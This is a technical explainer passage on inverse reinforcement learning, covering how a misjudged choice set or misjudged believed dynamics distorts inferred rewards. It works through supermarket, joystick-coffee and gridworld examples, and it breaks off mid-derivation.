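# Inferring rewards when a person's choice set or believed dynamics are misjudged

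## What must a learner assume in order to read a reward from a choice?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a numerical score for outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as much of it as possible. That works for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but it works badly for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to write the score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use those two chores to explain why researchers infer the score from human behaviour instead.

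Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell gave early methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. By their measure, the routes it recommended were 16 to 24 percent better.

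The *learner* is the robot or algorithm that infers the person's reward. The person moves through a series of *states* (where the car is, how full the cup is) by taking *actions*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that the person produces to show what they want. A *reward function* gives each trajectory a number that represents how much the person wants it. This number is often a weighted sum of measurable features, such as how far a cup tilts or how long a trip takes, and the learner has to find the weights.

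Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. An expert keeps steering back to one state, from which the next step returns to the same state with probability 0.4 and leads to two other states with probability 0.3 each. The expert may want to be in that state, or may only be using it to reach one of the other two. Ramachandran and Amir therefore assign a probability to every candidate reward function and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. The later work on misjudged choices builds on the same idea.

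### A model of a noisy chooser

To revise its probabilities after a choice, the learner needs to know how likely that choice was under each candidate reward. It needs, in other words, a model of how wants turn into behaviour. A very common one is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to everything from demonstrations to switching a robot off:

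$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person picked, $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $C$ is the *choice set*, the options the person was choosing from. The sum in the denominator runs over every option $c'$ in $C$, including $c$. The exponential turns each reward into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

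The parameter $\beta \geq 0$ measures how reliably the person picks better options over worse ones. When $\beta$ is zero, the person is equally likely to pick any option, whatever they want, so a demonstration carries no information about the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes this point feature by feature. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person always picks the best option available. The learner can then infer only that the chosen option has a reward at least as high as every other option in $C$.

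This formula has more than one justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of someone whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a smaller $\beta$. Economists, who call the same expression the multinomial logit, assume instead that the person always takes the best option, but that the observer can't see part of what the person cares about, so the choices look random. Rawat and Rust show that this assumption gives the same formula if the unseen part follows a particular bell-shaped distribution.

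Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood of the choice into a revised belief about the reward:

$$P(r \mid c, C) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C)\,P(r')}$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the learner's probability for the reward function $r$ before the choice, and the left-hand side is the posterior, its probability after the choice. The denominator sums the same product over all candidate rewards $r'$ so that the posteriors sum to 1. If the person makes several independent choices, the learner multiplies their likelihoods.

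No one chooses exactly like this. *Misspecification* is any difference between the learner's model of how a person chooses and how they really choose. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that some of it will always remain outside very narrow domains. A complete model of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer most of the main questions of cognitive science. How much misspecification matters depends partly on the learner's purpose. A learner that only has to imitate someone can use the wrong reward function as long as it helps reproduce the behaviour. But if the aim is to find out what the person wants, the reward itself has to be right, so it matters a good deal whether a slight error in the model produces a slight or a large error in the reward.

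A wrong $\beta$ is a fairly mild error because it changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of outcomes. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the formula, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats a person who is more or less random than the learner assumes as a person with a rescaled reward. Errors in the choice set $C$, or in what the person expected each option to lead to, can also change the ranking.

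### The choice set fixes the denominator

The formula has one symbol for the choice set, but in practice there are two sets. The *actual choice set* contains the options the person could give and did consider. The *assumed choice set* contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing among, and the learner can sum only over this set.

The sum in the denominator rescales the weights, but it cannot be dropped because its value differs between candidate rewards. An option the person did not choose adds a large term to the sum under any reward function that rates it highly, which makes the observed choice less likely under that function. Every unchosen option is therefore evidence against the reward functions that favour it, provided the person really did turn it down.

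*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the problem with a trip to the supermarket. The shelf holds an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

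Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about whether the shopper values packaging or quantity. Under each hypothesis, the favoured packet has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. With $\beta = 2$, a packet with reward 1 has weight $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and a packet with reward 0 has weight 1.

| Assumed choice set | Chance of buying the flashy packet if the shopper values packaging | Chance if the shopper values quantity | Posterior for packaging |
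|---|---|---|---|
| Both packets | 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 | 1 / 8.39 = 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Flashy packet only | 7.39 / 7.39 = 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0.50 |

If the learner assumes that both packets were available, one purchase raises the probability of the packaging hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.88. If it assumes that only the flashy packet was available, the purchase was certain under either hypothesis, so the probability stays at 0.5. That is correct here because the shopper never compared anything, so the purchase doesn't reveal a preference.

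More data makes the mistaken learner's error larger. Each time a shopper who keeps overlooking the plain packet makes another purchase, the learner's odds on packaging are multiplied by 7.39, and after three trips the learner gives packaging a probability of 0.998. Tuning $\beta$ does not correct the error. A single purchase gives a probability of 0.62 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.99 with $\beta = 5$, and no positive value of $\beta$ brings it back to a half.

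The learner also cannot tell from the purchases that something is wrong. If the shopper had bought an item outside the assumed set, the learner would have seen an event to which it had assigned probability zero, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. The flashy packet belongs to both sets, so buying it does not trigger this fallback. Freedman and colleagues study undetected errors of this kind and sort them into five classes with very different effects.

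### Believed dynamics fix what each action was worth

The peanut calculation treats each packet as an outcome with a known reward. In most tasks, though, a person picks an action and judges it by where they expect it to lead. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use a standard version of the model for this case, which replaces the reward of an option with the expected value of an action:

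$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward for that step, and $V(s')$ is the value of what can follow from $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Replacing $r$ with $Q$ in the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of an action. Since $V$ depends on the values of later actions, $Q$ depends on the dynamics $T$ at every future step as well as the current one.

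$T$ could stand for the real dynamics or for the person's *believed dynamics*, the ones they expected and acted on, which may differ from the real ones. Learners have usually used the real dynamics, which assumes that the person's beliefs were correct. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner still makes this assumption if it doesn't model the dynamics. Methods that work directly from recorded transitions make it implicitly, because the transitions record what happened rather than what the person thought would happen.

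People's expectations are often wrong in everyday situations. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, and they cite a cognitive science experiment in which people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. A learner that assumes the driver had perfect knowledge of the ice must attribute the skid either to chance or to what the driver wanted.

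Suppose the shopper now looks at both packets but misjudges their contents, giving the flashy one a 0.9 chance of holding more peanuts and the plain one a 0.1 chance. A shopper who values quantity then expects a reward of 0.9 from the flashy packet and 0.1 from the plain one, and buys the flashy packet with probability $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+e^{0.2}) \approx 0.83$. A learner that uses the true contents puts that probability at 0.12 and again infers a 0.88 probability that the shopper values packaging. A learner that uses the shopper's own expectations infers 0.51. Both learners assume the correct choice set, so the first learner's error comes entirely from its wrong assumption about the shopper's beliefs.

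In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, the step can be explained as a gateway to the other two states only if the expert knew it could lead there. Ramachandran and Amir assume the expert knew this, because they define the problem so that the learner is given the real dynamics and the expert maximises reward under them.

### Why an option may be missing

The simplest reason a person might not choose an available option is that they did not notice it. Economists study this as limited attention, and often model it with a *consideration set*, the part of the menu that the person looks at. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) uses a version in which a price threshold eliminates some alternatives before the buyer compares the rest, and notes that the standard arguments for inferring preferences from choices fail when attention is limited.

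An option can also be missing because the person is physically unable to produce it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and the user is a novice, so the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of the coffee. If the learner assumes the user could have spilled any amount from none to all of it, the demonstration spills more than most of the alternatives. A learner comparing "wants the cup upright" with "wants the coffee spilled" then favours the second for any $\beta$ above zero. The user has no false beliefs, since they know what an upright cup looks like and that the arm could hold one.

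The remaining case is an option that the person wrongly believes to be impossible. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulate a person walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat, where one option is a Noodle Shop. If the walker does not believe that the shop is open, how much they like noodles does not affect their route. The observed route is equally probable whether they love noodles or hate them, so the likelihood is flat, as it was with the unnoticed peanuts.

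This last case is also an error about dynamics. The walker expects to find the Noodle Shop locked, which is false if the shop is open. A learner could represent this by removing the shop from the choice set, or by keeping it there with the low expected value of a wasted trip. These differ slightly under the Boltzmann formula, because a wasted trip still adds a small term to the denominator. But that term does not depend on how much the walker likes noodles, and it shrinks towards zero as the expected value of the trip falls, so the two descriptions nearly agree when the trip would waste enough time.

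A person may also believe an option is available when it is not. In the episode that Evans and colleagues analyse, the Noodle Shop is closed, though the walker may not know it, and the walker takes a long way round and ends up at a vegetarian café. A learner that assumes the walker knew about the closure has to attribute the detour to randomness or to a deliberate effort to avoid a tempting donut shop. If the learner allows for a false belief, it can also explain the detour by supposing that the walker wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

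## Why does a pairwise query fix the choice set when a demonstration does not?

With the supermarket shopper, the novice with the joystick and the walker looking for noodles, the learner saw what the person did but had to guess what else they could have done. A *pairwise query* removes the guess because the learner shows the person two options and asks which is better. Jeon and colleagues write demonstrations and queries in the same form, which makes it easy to see how they differ.

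### Feedback as a choice from a set

Their framework, *reward-rational choice*, describes any piece of feedback with two ingredients. One is the set of options the person chose from. The other is a *grounding function*, written $\psi$, which maps each option to a trajectory of the robot or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and people often guide robots by other means. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, but the routes that stay off the water do. The probability of choosing option $c$ becomes

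$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\bigr)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\bigl(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\bigr)}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula, except that it uses the average reward of the trajectories $\xi$ that an option stands for instead of the option's own reward.

| Feedback | Options in the set | What an option stands for | Who or what determines the set | Can the learner see it? |
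|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two displayed trajectories | Itself | The learner | Yes |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself | The person's skill and attention, and the controls | No |
| Correction (a push on a moving robot arm) | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position | The person's reach and strength | No |
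| Switching the robot off | Press the switch or leave it alone | Standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned | The designer of the switch | Mostly |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of the trajectories that fit the instruction | The person's vocabulary, and what they think the robot understands | No |
| Proxy reward (a hand-written score that works in the training environments) | Every score the engineer might have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that score | The engineer's knowledge and imagination | No |
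| State of the world | Every state in which people could have left the place | The past actions that would have led to that state | What people there were able to do | No |

Jeon and colleagues call a choice set *explicit* if the person sees the options laid out and *implicit* if the learner has to assume them. Implicit sets are useful because the person can search among possible demonstrations for the learner, even though nobody could list them all. But the learner may assume the wrong set.

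The assumed choice set affects what the learner concludes even in simple cases. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The learner can reason this way only if "stand still" was among the instructions the person considered. A robot that finds a pristine carpet beside a paved path can infer that people avoided the carpet, provided they had the chance to walk on it. If someone laid the carpet that morning, its condition is not evidence of what people want.

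Researchers have modelled the same press of an off switch with different choice sets, though the switch seems as explicit as a comparison. Jeon and colleagues use two options. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person saw the robot's whole planned path and picked the best moment to stop it, so every step is an option. Jeon and colleagues also suggest a wider set that includes pushing the arm and giving an instruction, since a person who reaches for the switch has decided against both. Each set gives the probability of the press a different denominator, and none allows for a person who wasn't watching.

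The learner also needs to know what the options stand for. Someone who trains a robot with a reward button and a punishment button has two visible options. But people tend to punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues ground the punishment button to the trajectory the person expected, which the learner may never see. For ratings, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists the possible scores as the options and grounds them all to the trajectory being rated. The formula then makes all scores equally likely whatever the reward, so a further rule is needed to connect scores to rewards. Jeon and colleagues expect their framework to cover many kinds of feedback but not all. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

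### Two known terms or an unknown number

For a query that shows trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and for a demonstration $\xi_D$, the formula gives

$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} \qquad\qquad P(\xi_D) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of trajectories the person could have demonstrated. The learner wrote both options in the query, so for any candidate reward it can work out both terms of the denominator. The person may have thought of a third option that beats them both, but they could not give it as an answer, so it doesn't belong in the sum.

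The denominator of a demonstration's likelihood covers everything the person might have done. Those options depend on the person's skill, what they noticed and what the controls let them do, and a recording of the demonstration shows none of these.

This sum has two separate problems. The better-known one is computational. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that the set is large and possibly infinite, so practical methods have to sample or approximate it. The other problem appears in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) on training chatbots, where a demonstration is an expert's written reply to a prompt. They point out that learning a reward from such replies assumes complete information about the available choices. Language models build text from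 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Zeng and colleagues give the Llama 3 model a vocabulary of 128,000 of them. That makes about $10^{51}$ possible replies of just ten tokens, and no expert weighed more than a handful before writing one. Better computation helps only with the first problem, because a more accurate sum would still include replies the expert never considered.

Some methods avoid listing the options. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) update the learner's belief by multiplying the prior by $e^{\beta r(\xi_D)}$, without dividing by a sum over the options. This assumes that the sum is the same under every candidate reward, which it generally isn't. If a shopper noticed only the flashy packet, a learner that leaves out the sum makes the same mistake as one that assumes the shopper compared both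 packets.

Brown and colleagues instead build the choice set from trajectories the learner already has. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as better than everything the robot does during training. The alternatives are now known, but the person never compared the demonstration with them. If the joystick novice spills most of the coffee and the robot later learns to carry the cup level, the method still ranks the novice's demonstration higher. The published tests could not show how often this matters, because the simulated demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, which is about as skilled as a demonstrator can be.

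Now suppose the learner shows the shopper both packets of peanuts, with their contents visible, and asks which they would rather have. The shopper picks the fuller one. With $\beta = 2$ as before, that answer raises the probability that the shopper values quantity from 0.5 to 0.88. The mistaken learner made the same calculation in the supermarket example, but this time the shopper did compare both packets.

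Each answer in favour of the fuller packet cancels one purchase that the learner has misread. After three misread purchases, the learner needs three such answers to return to even odds and a fourth to reach 0.88 for quantity. This works only if the shopper looks at both packets before answering, because an unread option is effectively missing from the choice set.

### The person can see how each option ends

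A query also removes most of the guesswork about believed dynamics. Where the dynamics involve chance, as Ghosal and colleagues note, a demonstrator can't select a trajectory in advance. They can only select actions, one state at a time, so the probability of the whole demonstration is a product:

$$P(\xi_D) = \prod_{t} \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_t, a_t)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s_t, b)}}$$

Each $Q$ depends on the person's believed dynamics, but the formula for a comparison contains only $r(\xi_1)$ and $r(\xi_2)$, because the person is judging two runs that have already happened.

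The learner can show the driver who skidded on the icy road two recordings, one of a car that brakes late and skids and one of a car that brakes early and stops. The driver can then say which is better without knowing anything about friction on ice. The recordings have to be complete, because if a clip stops just before the skid, the driver again has to predict what the car will do.

Watching a movement also takes less skill than performing it. The joystick novice can't carry the coffee level but can recognise a level cup. Ghosal and colleagues tested something similar in a small navigation game with slippery controls for demonstrations. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparison answers for each of five reward functions. They answered the comparisons almost perfectly, while the learner did better on their demonstrations once it had estimated how unreliable those were.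 Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations hard on purpose, so the study is evidence that an interface can make demonstrations less reliable than comparisons, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is on an ordinary robot.

Even skilled demonstrators may not show what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A learner would miss this preference if it copied their driving, but could discover it by asking them to compare two rides.

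### What a query costs

The drawback of a small, known choice set is that the answer carries little information. According to Bıyık and colleagues, a comparison between two options yields at most one bit, enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Noise lowers this further. In the peanut query, the shopper gives the misleading answer 12 percent of the time, so the learner gains only about 0.47 bits on average. A demonstration picked from 1,000 distinct trajectories could carry up to $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, as much as ten perfectly answered queries.

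Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two routes that both reach the goal, one over the rug and one around it. From their answer, the learner can infer whether they mind the robot walking on the rug, but not how much they care about the goal. A single demonstration of the route around the rug also rules out rewards that make the goal undesirable, because the person could have stopped short of it, and rewards that favour dirtying the rug, because the person could have grazed its edge. Both inferences depend on the learner's assumption that those other trajectories were available.

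A badly chosen query can provide far less than one bit of information. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that asks whether it should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which few passengers could answer. They also prove that a popular rule for choosing queries, which favours questions whose answers the learner finds hardest to predict, gives its top score to a query with two identical options. Their alternative picks questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

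Demonstrations carry a lot of information and queries are precise, so several research groups have used demonstrations first and queries afterwards. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner in a set of grid worlds that could pick either kind of feedback at each step. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model, demonstrations followed by queries give at least as much information as the reverse order, because the learner can choose better queries once it has seen a demonstration, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives.

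These results assume that the learner models the demonstrator correctly. In Jeon and colleagues' simulation, the demonstrator chose the best trajectory from the same set the learner assumed. A learner that assumes the wrong set revises its beliefs just as firmly, as the one in the supermarket did.

Demonstrations can lose their advantage over comparisons even when the learner has the right choice set. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when the person is very noisy, with the same $\beta$ for both. Someone who picks almost at random from a huge set will usually choose a trajectory that reveals little about the reward, but the learner can leave such trajectories out of a two-option query.

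### Edits and conversation logs

Queries also take people's time, and Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that chatbot users rarely give explicit feedback. Ordinary use produces huge amounts of behaviour, and recent work tries to learn from it, but the choice set then becomes implicit again.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies writing assistants whose users correct a draft before using it. The learner can treat the corrected text as a demonstration, the best of everything the user could have written, or as a comparison, in which the user preferred the corrected text to the draft. The choice set for the comparison contains only those two texts, and the learner has both. The two readings differ most when the user changes nothing. If the learner treats the untouched draft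 as a demonstration, it concludes that the draft is the best possible text, though the user may have been in a hurry. If it treats the draft as a comparison, it learns nothing, because the two texts are identical.

Misra and colleagues assume that the user has at least some minimum chance of turning any draft into the best response. When that chance is small, their guarantee for the demonstration reading allows an error that more data does not remove. They tested this with a language model playing the user. A "strong" user corrected everything they disliked, and a "weak" user corrected only some of it. The score was how much editing a strong user later had to do, relative to the length of the response, so lower is better.

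| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For summaries, the demonstration reading helped a lot when the editor was thorough and hardly at all when the editor was not, which fits the worry about options the user could have given but didn't. The comparison reading did better with weak editors on both tasks, but on summaries with strong editors it was worse than no training. Getting the choice set right evidently doesn't guarantee a good result, and the models trained on comparisons in this experiment also tended to repeat themselves.

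The choice set is even harder to infer from conversation logs, because a user can reply with anything or stop replying. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the user's next message, check which tokens of its earlier response become less likely given that message, and train it to avoid them. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on a standard helpfulness test from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. With a random sample of unfiltered conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7 percent, and performance on mathematics and coding fell slightly.

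The method learns only from users who wrote again. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the filtered collection because they had no follow-up. Leaving was one of each user's options, and it could have meant satisfaction or disgust. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also trained on the text of users' follow-ups, which improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

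Chang and colleagues came closer to recording attention by tracking the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot responses. Adding these signals to a model that predicts users' preferences raised its accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. A learner could also use a gaze record to estimate which options a person had looked at, and therefore which belong in the denominator, but Chang and colleagues used theirs only to predict preferences.

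## Which choice-set errors reverse the inferred reward, and which do little harm?

A learner that works from demonstrations, edits or conversation logs has to assume a choice set, and it will often assume the wrong one. Some wrong sets hardly affect the inferred reward, while others lead the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants. To test which errors have which effect, Freedman and colleagues sorted them by whether the person had access to the best option and by how the assumed set overlaps with the actual one.

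### Five classes of error

The best option is the one with the highest true reward among all the options in either set. In the A classes, both sets contain it. In the B classes, only the assumed set does, so the learner believes the person turned down an option better than any they actually had. The number in the class name is 1 if the assumed set is a subset of the actual set, 2 if it is a superset, and 3 if the two partly overlap.

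The joystick novice from earlier illustrates all of them. We label each way of carrying the cup with the percentage of coffee that stays in it, and assume the novice wants to keep as much as possible.

| Class | Where the best option is | Assumed set, compared with the actual one | Example of an actual set | Example of an assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Subset | 0, 25, 100 | 25, 100 |
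| A2 | In both sets | Superset | 25, 100 | 0, 25, 100 |
| A3 | In both sets | Partial overlap | 0, 50, 100 | 25, 75, 100 |
| B2 | In the assumed set only | Superset | 0, 25 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| B3 | In the assumed set only | Partial overlap | 0, 25 | 25, 50, 75, 100 |

If every assumed option also belongs to the actual set, the assumed set can't contain an option that the person lacked, so Class B1 would be empty.

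The best option could also be in the person's actual choice set but missing from the set the learner assumes. Freedman and colleagues leave this case out because a person who always picks the best option would pick one outside the assumed set. That choice would reveal the learner's mistake, as a similar purchase by the supermarket shopper would. A person who chooses noisily might settle for an option in both sets, and that choice would not reveal the mistake.

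A learner can easily lose this warning by accident. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that a learner sees the demonstration before it infers anything, so it can add the demonstration to its assumed set. If the demonstration was the best option across both sets, this leaves an A-class error. But if the assumed set already contained something better that the person couldn't do, adding the demonstration creates a B-class error, and the learner no longer has any sign of it.

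A learner can't determine its class of error from the choice and the choice sets alone, because the class also depends on the true reward. In the supermarket example, the shopper noticed only the flashy packet, but the learner assumed the shopper had compared both packets and inferred a preference for flashy packaging. If the shopper does prefer flashy packaging, this is an A2 error and the inference is right. If the shopper values quantity, the same purchase and choice sets produce a B2 error, and the inference is backwards.

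### The gridworld experiment

Freedman and colleagues simulated four gridworlds, each 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner and moves one square at a time, in any direction including diagonally, until it reaches a goal in the bottom right corner or has taken 35 steps. Each square has a lava level between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: the lava crossed, the number of steps taken, and whether the robot reaches the goal. The learner was given the goal's weight, 2.0, and started with a uniform prior over the other two weights, which could be positive or negative.

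For each grid, the researchers collected every path that is best under at least one candidate reward, then randomly drew actual and assumed choice sets from these paths. They drew six pairs of sets per class in each grid, for a total of 24 trials per class. They discarded pairs in which the person's choice fell outside the assumed set.

In each trial, a simulated person gave one demonstration, the best in their actual set. The learner then inferred the reward twice, once with the actual set and once with the assumed set, and each time planned a path using the average reward weights from that inference. Regret is the true reward of the path planned with the actual set minus that of the path planned with the assumed set. Zero regret means the assumed set did no harm, and negative regret means it led to a better path than the actual set did.

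| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not given | not given |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not given | not given |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every class. Most of the wrong choice sets changed the learner's beliefs too little to change its route, because the same path can be best over a range of reward weights.

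The B3 mean therefore comes from a few very bad trials. The worst lost 24.7 units of reward, more than twelve times the value of reaching the goal, and without it the mean would fall from 2.06 to 1.07. The standard deviation is so large that at least one other trial must have had a regret of about 10 or more. With only 24 trials, the standard error of the mean is about 1.3, so the experiment provides little information about the average regret from a B3 error. It does show that a B3 error can cause far more regret than any A3 or B2 error observed. The B3 and B2 means are both less than two standard errors from zero.

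The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images down to the last printed digit. Separate random draws would not produce that, so the A2 trials are evidently the A1 trials with the two sets swapped, and they don't count as independent evidence.

Randomly drawn sets are also unrealistic, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, so they built a fifth grid around a mistake people might really make. People often take "goal" to mean the place where you finish, so the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several and considered every path that is best under some reward. Its choice set therefore had one extra path, which avoids the lava completely but never reaches the goal.

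The person didn't think of the lava-free path, so they demonstrated a long one that crosses some lava. The learner inferred that they had considered and rejected the lava-free path, and the regret was 0.666. If the lava-free path was the best option, as the description implies, this is a B2 error with about three times the average B2 regret, even though the two choice sets differ by only one path. This is only one hand-built case, but a person overlooking a path is a more believable cause of error than a random draw.

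All these results come from one demonstration per trial. Repeated demonstrations from a person with the same blind spot would compound the error, as the shopper's repeated purchases did.

### Why some errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the expected regret from assuming the wrong choice set is exactly zero, which explains the near-zero means in the A classes.

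Let $X$ be the actual set, $Y$ the assumed set, and $c_X$ the best option in $X$, which the person picks. The first condition is that the pair $(X, Y)$ is as likely as the swapped pair $(Y, X)$. The second is that the person would pick the same option from either set, so $c_X = c_Y$ for every pair that can occur.

For the proof, let $R(Z, c)$ be the true reward earned by a learner that sees choice $c$, assumes the set $Z$, and acts on what it infers. The regret of assuming $Y$ when the actual set is $X$ is

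$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c_X) - R(Y, c_X)$$

Now swap the sets. The person picks $c_Y$, which is the same option as $c_X$, so

$$\text{Regret}(Y, X) = R(Y, c_Y) - R(X, c_Y) = R(Y, c_X) - R(X, c_X) = -\text{Regret}(X, Y)$$

Each pair is as likely as its swapped version, and their regrets cancel, so the average over all pairs is zero.

Knowing the right choice set is worth nothing on average because, under the second condition, the person does the same thing whichever of the two sets they have. Wherever assuming the wrong set does harm, swapping the two sets gives a case in which assuming the wrong set helps by the same amount.

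The proof never uses the Boltzmann formula and compares the learner only with itself, so it would also hold for a learner that drew absurd conclusions from every demonstration. Zero expected regret therefore doesn't mean that the learner infers the reward well. Individual errors can still do harm when expected regret is zero, since single A3 trials had regrets of up to 1.17, more than half the value of the goal.

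Both conditions hold for A1 and A2 together if each is equally likely, because swapping the sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error and the person picks the same best option either way. They also hold for A3 alone, because a swapped A3 pair is still an A3 pair. The observed A3 mean of −0.001 fits this.

The second condition fails in the B classes. In the B2 example from the first table, the novice can keep 0 or 25 percent of the coffee and keeps 25. If the sets were swapped, the person could keep all of it and would do so, which is a choice outside the learner's assumed set of 0 and 25 percent. Swapping the sets in a B2 or B3 error always produces this detectable case. The experiment leaves such cases out, which removes the trials that might have balanced the harmful ones.

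The first condition is doubtful in practice. Jonnavittula and Losey note that inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes the person could have given any feasible trajectory. A learner that assumes this has a choice set at least as large as the person's, so it makes A2 and B2 errors but never A1 errors. The theorem's reassurance therefore doesn't apply to it. Freedman and colleagues' advice on how large a set to assume is based on the A2 and B3 results.

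Noise breaks the second condition even in the A classes. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the reward equals the fraction of coffee kept. A person choosing between keeping 25 percent and keeping all of it keeps it all about 82 percent of the time. If they could also drop the whole cup, they would keep it all about 74 percent of the time. The choice probabilities differ between the two sets, so the regrets need not cancel exactly.

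### When a choice points the wrong way

The theorem explains an average but doesn't identify which errors reverse the reward. For linear rewards, a simple test does. Write the reward as $r(\xi) = \theta \cdot \varphi(\xi)$, where $\varphi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory and $\theta$ lists their weights. One common way to fit $\theta$ is to start somewhere and repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that makes the demonstration more likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this direction is the demonstration's features minus the features the learner expects under its current weights. For an assumed set $C_R$ in a world without chance, this gives

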